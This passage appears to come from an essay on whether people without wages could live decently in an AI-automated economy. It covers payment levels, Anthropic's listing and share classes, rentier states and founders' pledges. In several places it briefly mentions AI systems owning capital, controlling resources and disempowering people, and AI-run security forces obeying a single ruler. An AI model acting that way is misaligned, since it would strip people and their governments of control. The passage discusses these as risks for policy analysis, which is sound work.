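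Leicht concedes that nobody yet knows how much harm a few months' lag will do. A government with savings could also soften the decline by buying shares in AI companies abroad, even if its own country has no such companies.

### Reasons to expect fortunes to change hands

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that inequality would grow without limit if all of Trammell and Patel's premises held. He calls that inference basic maths but disputes the premises, several of which they never state. Their argument requires people to remain the main owners of capital, but AI systems might end up owning it themselves. It also requires governments to respect private property at any scale and redistribute little. The constrained-majority scenario partly answers these objections by assuming that people stay in control, but it doesn't guarantee that voters would leave the property alone.

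Scott Alexander raised similar doubts in his Astral Codex Ten essay on why it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. He was responding to Laine's prediction of frozen social ranks and gave eight reasons it might fail. Four concern other futures or much later times: AI kills everyone, AI makes property meaningless, people settle other stars, or they move into virtual worlds. The other four could matter within a few decades.

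Alexander thinks government action is pretty likely, because voters who reject wealth taxes while capitalism still drives growth might feel differently about taxing rich people who live forever and no longer work. Piketty (2025) points the same way in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, which describes a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century and calls inequality a political construction that people can reverse. However, he credits much of that movement to revolts and trade unions, and unions have little power when nobody needs their members' work.

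Large families could also divide a fortune. If each parent has four heirs, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander doubts that this would be enough. At a return of 5%, a fortune takes 28 years to quadruple, so splitting it four ways each generation roughly cancels the growth. At 30%, it quadruples in just over five years, much faster than heirs would divide it. Some rich people would also have few children and so divide their fortunes less.

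He next considers differences among people who start with nothing. He imagines a basic income of $50,000 and returns of around a thousandfold a year, so that anyone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later. Lower returns give a similar result over a longer time, since someone who invests $25,000 every year at 20% has about $30 million after 30 years. Thrifty people could become far richer than their neighbours, and older people far richer than younger ones. But this requires a payment well above the cost of living, because an income that covers only food and rent leaves nothing to invest.

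The last of the four is that there may be little left to buy except prestige goods. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* goes further and asks why it should matter who owns the robots if everybody's material wants are met. But as Zvi points out to people who trust markets to solve the problem, a person whose work has no value starves even as prices fall, unless they have enough capital or there is some redistribution.

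### New bottlenecks and competition

Some critics expect AI to change who is rich. They argue that when AI makes skilled work cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce, perhaps chip factories, electricity or rare minerals, and people who own other things fall behind. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, starts from the same idea about scarcity. Workers receive the income if human company turns out to be scarce, but owners of capital receive it if the scarce things are chip factories and power stations. A shift from one kind of capital to another would replace some of the richest people without increasing their number. So while it is good evidence that the same people won't all stay rich, it is weak evidence against concentrated ownership, especially as a rich investor can hold a little of everything.

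Competition could also keep AI companies from becoming very profitable. Alexander points out that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM and the internet did not enrich Yahoo. Trammell and Patel accept this general pattern and give the example of railways, where most of the growth they made possible went to people who traded the goods they carried. Growiec and colleagues' result that AI software earns nothing in the long run suggests the same outcome. The profits that AI developers lose would go partly to customers through lower prices and partly to the owners of chips, energy and other things that AI needs, who could be as few as the owners of AI companies.

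### Anthropic's listing

Public listings are the most direct way for ordinary people to become owners. Alexander argues in an open thread on Astral Codex Ten that nobody has to join an AI company to benefit from it, since anyone can buy shares in Google, or get a small indirect stake in OpenAI and Anthropic through Microsoft and Amazon. If the economy grew a hundredfold, he adds, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. (This assumes that shares grow as fast as the economy.)

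Events in 2026 partly support him. Trammell and Patel complained in their essay that the sultan of Oman could buy into Elon Musk's company xAI while American retirement savers could not. xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to ArcaMax, and SpaceX went public in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share offering in history, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

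Most of Anthropic's growth in value came before the public could buy shares directly. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) put the company's value at $183 billion in September 2025 and about $350 billion about two months later. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, eight times the September figure. Some of that increase was new money from investors, so the value of each share grew proportionally less than the value of the company.

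The public also got only a small piece, since the shares on sale amounted to about 5% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of those shares for small investors, or roughly 1% of the company. The seven founders own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Index funds should spread ownership somewhat further, since by one estimate they will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

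Even on the first day, returns depended on when investors bought. Trading opened at $111.50, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports a close of just over $97. By then, investors who got shares at the offer price had gained 17%, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 13%.

Buyers of the shares got very little control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares that separate financial rights from votes. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Together, these have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the founders control jointly through their own company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither the Class F share nor the Class T share carries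 any right to profits.

The founders can therefore give away their ordinary shares without losing the Class F vote, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some usual requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

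Anthropic says it chose this arrangement so that it can put safety and the public good ahead of profit, and it warns investors in its filing that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power even more, in Musk alone. A household that buys these shares gets a claim on future profits and almost no say in what the company does. Trammell and Patel want governments to spread capital widely partly because they think this would spread power too. If the capital consisted of shares like Anthropic's Class A stock, even an equal distribution would leave the founders and the trust in charge.

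## Work out what everyone else could afford

Whether the floor is reasonable depends on the yardstick, and the usual yardsticks give very different answers.

### Poverty lines, budgets and capabilities

A poverty line is an amount of money below which an agency counts someone as poor. The American guidelines for 2026 are $15,960 a year for one person and $33,000 for a family of four (Federal Register, 2026). The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, and 10.4% of people lived below it in 2024, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *March 2026 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform* (2026).

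Comparing a payment with a poverty line is easy, but it doesn't show what the money buys. The American line is the same in all 48 contiguous states, whatever the local rent. Lines can also move without any change in how people live. When the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 in June 2025, the count of extremely poor people rose by 125 million, though, as Our World in Data (2025) points out, the world had not become poorer.

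A budget lists what a household needs and prices it. For the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), researchers asked 13 groups of seven to nine members of the public what people need to live with dignity. The groups' list includes a second-hand car for families, a holiday in Britain, regular haircuts and the cheapest Netflix subscription. To afford this standard of living, a single adult has to earn £31,500 a year, and a couple with two children £77,400 between them. After housing costs, British benefits for people without work cover only 24% of what a childless working-age household needs and 28% of what a couple with children needs. A country can therefore be rich for a long time without guaranteeing everyone this standard of living.

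This kind of budget rises with a society's standard of living. The British groups have treated home internet as essential since 2014, and similar groups in an automated economy would probably add an AI assistant. *A Dignified Standard of Living in Mexico*, a pilot of the same method, defends this by arguing that the people who live in a society, not experts, should define its minimum. A weakness of the method is that people who have gone without something for a generation may no longer think to ask for it.

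Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, avoid that problem by using one inventory of material goods for everybody. The inventory is very basic, allowing nine years of schooling and 30 square metres of floor space for a family of three. McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, costed it for Britain in 2012 and compared it with a fuller budget based on the public's own standard. The inventory excludes computers, meals out, furniture, courts and fire brigades. It would have taken 27% of the country's actual spending, and the fuller budget 65%. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland* uses a more recent version that adds furniture, cleaning products and public indoor space.

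Other writers look at what people are able to do and be, which philosophers call capabilities. Martha Nussbaum's list includes bodily health, friendship, play, and control over one's surroundings through politics and property. The household described at the start would do well on health and play but badly on control. A budget could not show this lack of control, because control has no price. But a list of capabilities gives no amounts, so nobody can use it to set the size of a payment. The calculations below therefore use poverty lines and budgets, and the limits on access that these measures miss are covered afterwards.

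### Five percent of a larger economy

American output per head was $90,012 in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product per capita*. If it grew tenfold after inflation and the government shared 5% of it equally, everyone, including children, would get about $45,000 a year. World output per head was $13,631 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World*. The same growth and share would give everyone on Earth about $6,800 a year.

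The next table shows how much growth is needed for a 5% share to reach each yardstick. It converts the British budgets at $1.35 to the pound.

| Yardstick | Amount a year | Growth needed, sharing US output | Growth needed, sharing world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US poverty guideline, one person | $15,960 | 3.5 times | 23 times |
| US poverty guideline, family of four | $33,000 | 1.8 times | 12 times |
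| British budget, single adult | $42,500 | 9.4 times | 62 times |
| British budget, couple with two children | $104,500 | 5.8 times | 38 times |

Families reach each yardstick sooner because a child brings in a full payment and costs less than an adult. The British rows are somewhat too demanding because they give pay before tax and the family budget includes childcare that parents without jobs would not need. But the British budget relies on a public health service. If Americans had to buy medical insurance out of the $45,000, they would have much less left.

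The result depends mostly on growth. Without it, 5% of American output is $4,500 a head, and a payment of $45,000 would take half of everything the country produces. For a 5% share to reach $45,000, output would have to grow tenfold, which takes 116 years at 2% a year and 14 years at the 18% that Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios eventually reach. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) collected growth forecasts in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, ranging from a gain of a few percent over a decade to explosive growth. They attribute the gap mainly to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. If growth is at the low end of these forecasts, we should not expect a 5% share to support a reasonable life anywhere.

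### Decent in one country, not worldwide

The American payment is more than six times the worldwide one because American output per head is more than six times the world average. No government can tax the whole world's output, only what its own economy produces. Emerging and developing economies produce about $7,500 a head and India $2,812, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates for 2026 reported by Scroll.in (2026). If output per head grew tenfold and 5% of it were shared, people would get about $3,750 a year in the average emerging or developing economy and about $1,400 in India. Tenfold growth may be too much to assume for these countries, because Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to slow or stop.

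The worldwide payment would buy more in poor countries, where prices are low. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126 trillion at market exchange rates, but at $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere. On these figures, the payment is $7,800 at market rates and about $13,800 at purchasing power parity. The second amount is still below the American guideline for one person, but it is several times the World Bank's higher poverty line of $8.30 a day, so it would be a great improvement for a large part of humanity.

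After tenfold growth, about 10% of world output would be enough to bring every person on Earth up to the American poverty guideline. But most of that output would come from rich countries, whose voters would have to send a large part of the money abroad every year. Rich countries have never done this on anything like that scale. The constrained-majority scenario is therefore much more plausible inside the United States or Norway than for the world as a whole.

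### What happens when prices change

The $45,000 is in today's money, so it already accounts for changes in average prices. Raising it because AI makes medicine or software cheaper would count those price falls twice. The danger is that prices rise faster than average for the things poorer households buy.

Land and other natural resources are the most likely cause. Their owners receive about 5% of income today. Trammell and Patel think this share may stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Land could become much more expensive even if the share stays at 5%. If output grows tenfold and the amount of land doesn't change, each acre earns ten times as much.

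Suppose a household at the income floor now spends 20% of its money on natural resources, including the land under its flat, the farmland that grows its food, and fuel. The prices of everything else it buys rise in line with average prices. If resources become ten times as expensive relative to average prices, the same purchases will cost the household 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as much on that measure.

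| Resource owners' share of income after tenfold growth | Price of resources | Cost of the old basket | What $45,000 buys, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | unchanged | unchanged | $45,000 |
| 1% | 2 times | 1.2 times | $37,500 |
| 5% (as now) | 10 times | 2.8 times | $16,000 |
| 10% | 20 times | 4.8 times | $9,400 |

A payment that looked comfortable buys a standard of living at the American poverty guideline if resource owners' share stays where it is now, and far less if that share doubles.

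These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because people change what they buy. In the third row, a household that halved its use of resources would get the equivalent of $25,000. It could also move. Blackwell, Padley and colleagues (2026) found in *How much does it cost to live in London?* that a minimum standard of living costs a single adult 78% more in Inner London than in urban Britain outside the capital, and rent is a main reason. Many people pay that rent to be near a job. Without jobs, they could take their payment somewhere cheaper, and city rents might fall as they left. They would give up living near relatives, friends and good hospitals, a loss that price indexes don't measure.

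Positional goods, which people value because others lack them, are a separate problem. Suppose a famous school sells its 100 places to the highest bidders. If every family receives another $45,000, the price rises and the same 100 families win. Even a hundredfold growth in output would not add a place, because a school with room for everybody would lose the exclusivity that families pay for. Nobody needs such a place for an adequate life by the standard of a household budget, though whether being shut out makes people unhappy is a separate question about wellbeing. Being shut out matters more if the school is the only way into the group that owns assets.

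### From relative to absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people could lose economic power to AI. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in economic decisions. This loss is easy to miss because the economy is growing fast and looks healthy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

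The constrained-majority scenario is close to the relative version, except that a small group of people still owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with AI systems that control resources themselves. The difference matters little to a household trying to pay its electricity bill, because the price depends on what other bidders will pay, whether they are AI systems or companies that belong to the AI's owners.

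Higher electricity prices could turn the relative version into the absolute one. If a server that draws one kilowatt earns its owner $1 an hour after other costs, the owner can pay up to $1 per kilowatt-hour. Living on McElroy and O'Neill's fuller British budget takes 165 gigajoules of energy per person a year, or about 46,000 kilowatt-hours, including the energy used to make what people buy. That energy costs $4,600 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour but $46,000 at $1, which is more than the whole payment.

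High prices would also encourage people to build power stations, and the price would then fall back towards the cost of building them. It would stay near $1 only if something stopped construction, such as a shortage of sites, minerals or permits. Households could also manage with much less energy. McElroy and O'Neill cite an estimate of 15.3 gigajoules a year for the barer inventory, which is less than a tenth of their own figure for the fuller budget and would cost $4,250 at $1 a kilowatt-hour. The lower estimate leaves out community services and government. Owners' consumption also matters, since *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* finds that providing a decent life for everyone can take twice as much energy in an unequal society.

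Land is the harder case because people can't make much more of it when its price rises. Companies that want land for solar farms or robot factories can outbid wheat farmers, and the price of bread then rises.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a second way people could lose access to necessities. As people's share of spending shrinks, firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for them and let the supply chains decay, until some necessities are no longer available. Entertainment could remain plentiful because thinking would be cheap, so a family might have endless films made to its taste but be unable to heat its flat. This seems less likely than people being outbid, at least with a payment on the scale of the central sum. Five percent of an economy ten times larger than today's is half of current US output, and firms would have good reason to serve a market that large.

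How well a payment holds its value depends heavily on its form. A fixed dollar amount loses value as land and energy become more expensive relative to other goods. A fixed share of output does better, but the table shows that it can still fall behind. A payment tied to the cost of a decent basket would hold its value as long as somebody was willing to fund it, but its cost could grow faster than the economy. Governments could also limit the bidding itself. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use for environmental reasons, as part of an economy meant to provide enough for all rather than endless growth. A cap on energy would restrain data centres, but it would also make energy more expensive for households unless each had a guaranteed allowance.

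### What money may not get them

Even a generous payment does not remove every limit. In 2026, the British researchers' groups still thought social housing was good enough, but decided that families could no longer count on getting it. The expected wait for a home with three or more bedrooms was 75.5 years in Mansfield, compared with 0.7 years in Tonbridge and Malling. The groups therefore based the budgets on private rents, which are higher. More money can make up for a lack of access in this way only where people can buy an alternative.

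New medicine may have no substitute. If a clinic can treat 100 patients a week and 1,000 want treatment, giving each of them $10,000 does not add any appointments. Money helps a patient jump the queue only if the other patients have less of it. This already happens on a small scale. A woman in one of the Edinburgh groups described dentists who see private patients at once but make public patients wait six weeks. AI might shorten such queues by doing the work of doctors, but trials and scarce ingredients could still delay supply. People on the floor would then get a treatment some years after the owners did. The delay would hardly matter for a cheap pill against a mild illness, but if the drug slowed ageing, some people could die before the price came down.

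The majority's access to computing power depends on its price and on whether developers will sell it to them. Suppose the economy spends a fifth of its output on computing, and people who live on the 5% payment spend a tenth of their money on it. Together they would use 2.5% of the computing power. That might be plenty for tutoring, medical advice and company, but very little for competing in business or research. Developers can also refuse to sell. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to a short list of customers shut out firms and governments that had plenty of money. A developer may have good reasons for such limits, such as preventing cyberattacks, but they would still leave most people with weaker tools than the owners have.

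A payment also does not give people legal standing, the ability to hold a right and have a court enforce it. Tenants in the British groups wanted security as well as an affordable rent, because a landlord who decides to sell can force a family to move away from its children's school. A larger payment would help the family find another flat but would not let them stay. The central sum divides output among everyone in the country, but a government could limit the money to citizens. A migrant who had lost her job to AI would then have neither a wage nor the payment.

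## Ask whether the support would last

Payments that cover a decent life at first would have to continue for decades. After thirty years, the people living on them may have nothing to offer that governments or owners of capital need. Whether the payments continue depends on who would still have a reason to fund them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* starts from the premise that governments and large companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can threaten whoever is in charge, by voting or revolting. Kindness is not the reason. A government that lives on income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A software company that needs scarce engineers gives them share options and free meals.

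AI takes away the financial reason to invest in people. Once a machine does the engineer's work for less, nobody profits from training or keeping the engineer. Drago and Laine apply this even to jobs that people want humans to do. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government gets no financial return from paying one if it will never tax the pupils' wages. Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure, because a state that spends its AI revenue on a UBI could fall behind one that spends it on more AI.

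Governments today rely heavily on taxing work. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. If American pay fell by three quarters and everything else stayed the same, revenue would halve just as more people needed support, and taxes on work would supply only a third of what was left. The government would have to turn to the AI companies for revenue. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which the companies agree to pay more tax and in return gain power over what the government funds.

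The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, whose governments are funded by income from the resource rather than by taxes on their people's work. These states are the closest thing to a real test of the argument.

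### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Writers on AI sometimes get these countries wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly false of Oman. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite $24 trillion worth of minerals underground. But unmined minerals bring in no money, and years of war have also done damage.

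*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) offers a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and the small circle around the president kept the oil money.

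Child mortality usually counts deaths before age five and infant mortality counts deaths before age one, so comparing the same measure would show a gap at least as wide. Timing explains some of the gap, though, because Oman had oil money from the late 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea began large-scale oil production only in the 1990s.

Oman's rulers at first spent little on public services. Sultan Said's 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they educated the people. By then, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. Its supporters were angriest about staying poor while the oil money grew. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British backing, and within days he ordered schools, clinics and water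 supplies. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. The oil money also let Qaboos spend more on the army.

Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil money would rather keep it, but share it when an organised movement threatens to take the government from them and better services could draw away its supporters. To test this beyond Oman, they compared each oil-rich country where such a movement appeared with a weighted mix of countries that had developed in the same way until then. After 15 years, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries, and access to health care and education had become more equal, though only left-wing movements had a clear effect. There was no consistent improvement where the government had no oil, or where rebels wanted to break away, because better services do not satisfy a demand for independence.

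Other differences between the countries might explain the pattern, but it fits Drago and Laine's premise well. It also suggests that a ruler who does not need his people's work may still pay for their support if he fears them. Oman under Qaboos resembles the constrained-majority scenario, since ordinary people got good public services but very little power.

How much the ruler shares seems to matter too. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) find that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively. Owners who make a token payment to keep the peace might therefore provoke conflict.

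Drago and Laine doubt that support won through fear is stable, because a regime can always go back to repression. Oman is evidence against this. Its army had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet the government still provides generous services today. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programmes are hard to withdraw once started, partly because cuts give opponents a cause to rally around. Support that lasted half a century, as Oman's has, would cover the whole medium term. But throughout that half century the sultan relied on human soldiers and police, and he could not be sure that they would put down a revolt over cuts.

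### Norway

Norway shares its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. Its public fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this sharing to good government, because Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

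That is encouraging for established democracies, though Drago and Laine think that few countries are governed well enough to copy Norway. More fundamentally, Norway does not show what a democracy would do if its people's work brought in almost nothing. Oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxing workers and the companies that employ them, so the government has never stopped needing its citizens.

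### Where AI differs from oil

Oil eventually runs out or loses its market, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and needs trained people for them. AI keeps improving, so a government that depends on it for revenue would have no such reason to prepare for a future without it. Even the most corrupt oil state also needs human officials and soldiers, and has to keep them loyal, because oil cannot do their work as AI might.

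Other differences from oil states work in people's favour. AI should cut the cost of medicine and teaching, which oil money does not do, so the same standard of service would cost the government less each year, though land and energy could still become more expensive. AI also belongs mostly to private companies, while the rulers of oil states usually control the oil themselves, so AI owners and politicians might have separate interests and limit each other's power. Carvalho's worst case removes that protection too, because security concerns draw the AI companies into a partnership with the state.

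Another reason for caution is that nobody has shown this effect for any windfall except oil. When Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from minerals or foreign aid, their result disappeared, though this test was weak because those sums were much smaller.

### Does democracy need useful citizens?

The literature on gradual disempowerment extends the argument about oil states to all states. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. If AI meets these needs instead, elections may continue, but governments can more easily ignore what voters want or take away their rights. *Position* concludes that countries should pass taxes on AI before governments lose their reasons to do so.

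Some historical evidence supports this. Drago and Laine take an example from a paper by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. Alexander describes a modern version, in which industrial states need educated workers to compete, and those workers gain enough power to demand democracy.

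Doing useful work does not guarantee people political influence. The serfs of the Russian Empire did most of the country's farm work, and *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* gives them as an example of people with no say in how their state was run. People can also keep political influence without being productive. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, and governments still spend heavily on them because they vote. But they are a weak precedent for a whole population, since they are a minority, most of them paid taxes for decades, and their working children would be angry if pensions were cut.

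*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens. But it expects power to pass to a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials, with no loss for humanity as a whole. This outcome is much closer to the constrained-majority scenario than to a world run by AI. The paper also argues that people would see a gradual loss coming and could respond with AI's help.

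This is the most hopeful point in the debate, but the warning might come late. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so voters could feel well off for most of the period when they still had bargaining power.

### While people can still vote

Redistribution could become easier in an automated democracy. Today, a government that taxes pay heavily has to worry that people will work less, and a generous benefit can make a low-paid job hardly worth taking. Both effects shrink the output that the government wants to share. If machines do the work, output does not fall when a person stays at home. (Taxes on capital can still discourage investment.)

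Growth also reduces the share of income that has to be redistributed. Alexander estimates that the United States government redistributes about 25% of income today. He thinks 1% would be enough after hundredfold growth, and 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Voters would then have to defend only a small part of the redistribution they already have, which is usually easier than winning something new.

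Rivalry between countries might make even a small share seem too expensive, depending on how much paying it would slow a country's growth. Suppose two equal economies each reinvest half of their output and grow by 18% a year. One then starts paying its people out of the money it would have invested, and its growth falls in proportion to the cut in investment.

| Share of output paid to the majority | Growth a year | Size after 20 years, compared with a rival that pays nothing |
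|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.6% | 6% smaller |
| 5% | 16.2% | 26% smaller |

A government could easily tolerate the first gap. The second might alarm a country that expected a war. But the comparison exaggerates the danger, because the rival would have to leave its own people with nothing and some of the money would come out of owners' consumption.

Drago and Laine think abundance might keep people comfortable even without power, but they doubt that this would last. They argue that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that tensions between countries have grown while the world has been richer than ever. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects agreement to be fairly easy, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Drago and Laine, however, expect AI to replace workers before it makes cooperation much easier. If they are right, the floor would be most at risk in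 the early years, before the economy has grown enough to make the payment cheap.

### The power to disrupt

People who produce nothing can still cause trouble, and *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests that power may consist of violence plus coordination. On this view, people gained a say because they had weapons and could act together. Qaboos built clinics for that reason, and Carvalho thinks the industrial countries likewise built their welfare states to head off socialist revolutions. A majority without jobs could block roads, cut power lines or surround a data centre.

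Strikes are a milder form of disruption, but they work only while somebody needs the strikers' labor. Dorrell cites Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after almost five months on strike, and American dockworkers, who later won protection against fully automated equipment. *Automation and Political Power* proposes keeping some production dependent on people so that they can always halt it. That would preserve their leverage, but the country would have to keep running part of its economy less efficiently while its rivals automated.

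Automated police and armies are the main threat to this kind of power. Dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator would no longer need them if AI systems did this work and obeyed only him. Drones and robots would follow any order to suppress a revolt. Drago and Laine add that surveillance could identify nearly every serious threat before it grew. Sultan Said lost power because his son and his British backers decided to remove him, and an automated guard with orders to protect him might have prevented that.

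The order in which machines take over different jobs therefore matters a lot. If AI replaces office workers long before robots can control a crowd, people will lose their wages while they can still frighten a government, and they can use those years to get the payment written into law. If automated policing comes first, they will have much less bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect robotics to hold back change in the physical world, which would give people some time to act, though nobody knows how much.

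A democracy could also keep people in its police and army, or require several separate authorities to approve any use of force by machines. *Automation and Political Power* applies the same idea to money. If several independent bodies make the payments, no single official can cut off a person's whole income. If two funds each paid half of a $45,000 income, someone who lost one payment would still have $22,500.

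### Gifts from vast fortunes

Owners might support the majority without pressure from voters or rebels, for example because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which AI eliminates skilled work, demand for mass-produced goods falls, and owners suffer along with everyone else.

This gives a company a reason to want customers with money, but it gives owners as a group much less reason to supply that money. Suppose a phone factory costs $1 billion to set up and each phone costs another $100 to make. Phones for 10,000 owners would cost about $1 billion in total, or $100,000 each. If the factory also made phones for ten million other people, the cost per phone would drop to about $200, but the total would rise to about $2 billion. Owners who had to give those people the money for their phones would pay about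 twice as much as before.

The other motive is generosity. In his January 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on moon ownership, Alexander joked that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, the worst outcome for anyone left behind is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander later admitted that he had probably got the tone wrong, but he stood by the reasoning. Even a small share of a very large fortune is a lot of money, and many people who are getting rich from AI say they want to give.

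If 1% of wealth is enough to support everyone after hundredfold growth, owners who held a tenth of all wealth could provide it by giving away only a tenth of what they had. Americans already give about 2% of their income to charity. But much of that goes to churches and universities, and donating to good causes is not the same as providing everyone with an income.

The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders is large enough to test the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that Amodei had warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge was then worth about $21 billion, based on Forbes' estimate of $3.7 billion per founder, and about $120 billion by the time the company listed in November.

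The next table divides that sum equally. The last column assumes that the shares grow as fast as the economy and that populations stay the same.

| | At the listing price | After hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total pledged | $120 billion | $12 trillion |
| Single gift to each American | $350 | $35,000 |
| Yearly payment to each American from a fund that pays out 5% | $18 | $1,800 |
| Yearly payment to each person on Earth from the same fund | $0.73 | $73 |

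Even if the founders' pledged shares grew a hundredfold, a permanent fund built from them would pay each American only about a ninth of today's poverty guideline for one person. Reaching the guideline would take nine such pledges for Americans alone, and far more for the whole world. If the shares grew a thousandfold while the economy grew a hundredfold, the fund could pay each American about $18,000 a year. Private giving could therefore support a whole country mainly in futures where a few people own an enormous share of everything, and everyone else would then depend on their choices.

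Donors also decide what their money is for. In June, Fortune (2026) described Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme that gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits for Anthropic's AI. The programme may do a lot of good, but it is no substitute for an income that people can spend as they like.

### What makes a pledge binding

A public promise binds a donor mainly through reputation. This can work well while the donor needs customers, employees and political allies, who may object if the promise is broken. An owner whose companies run without staff and sell mostly to other owners has less to fear from such objections.

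The law does little to secure support that a donor has only promised. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a bare promise of a future gift, though they have enforced some written pledges to charities, especially where the charity had already spent money in reliance on the pledge. Enforcement also requires someone with the right to sue. A university that holds a signed agreement for a new building might have that right, but a promise to help "the less fortunate" gives no particular person a claim.

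Donors bind themselves much more firmly when they transfer the shares to an irrevocable trust or a foundation. They can no longer take the shares back, and their heirs cannot inherit them. But a donor who appoints the trustees may still control the spending, and trustees usually choose the recipients. A family could rely on the payments only if the trust gave them a legal right to a stated amount or portion.

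Even an irrevocable trust needs courts to protect it, and a government that could seize an owner's shares could also seize a trust's. Within the next few decades, donors' delays are a more likely problem. A founder who plans to give at 80 may spend 40 years deciding, but the people who lose their wages first need the money early. An assessment should count pledged wealth only once the donor has transferred it, and should check who can change the payments afterwards.

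## Compare taxes, transfers and shared ownership

Governments can tax people who own or earn a lot and distribute the money, or they can give everyone a share of the capital. Taxes and transfers can make incomes more equal while leaving ownership almost unchanged, so people who own nothing still depend on the transfers continuing.

Growiec and colleagues compare the main instruments under partial and under full automation. Their model shows the direction of each instrument's effect on inequality but not its size, so the worked examples below use simple invented economies.

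### Who pays for a basic income

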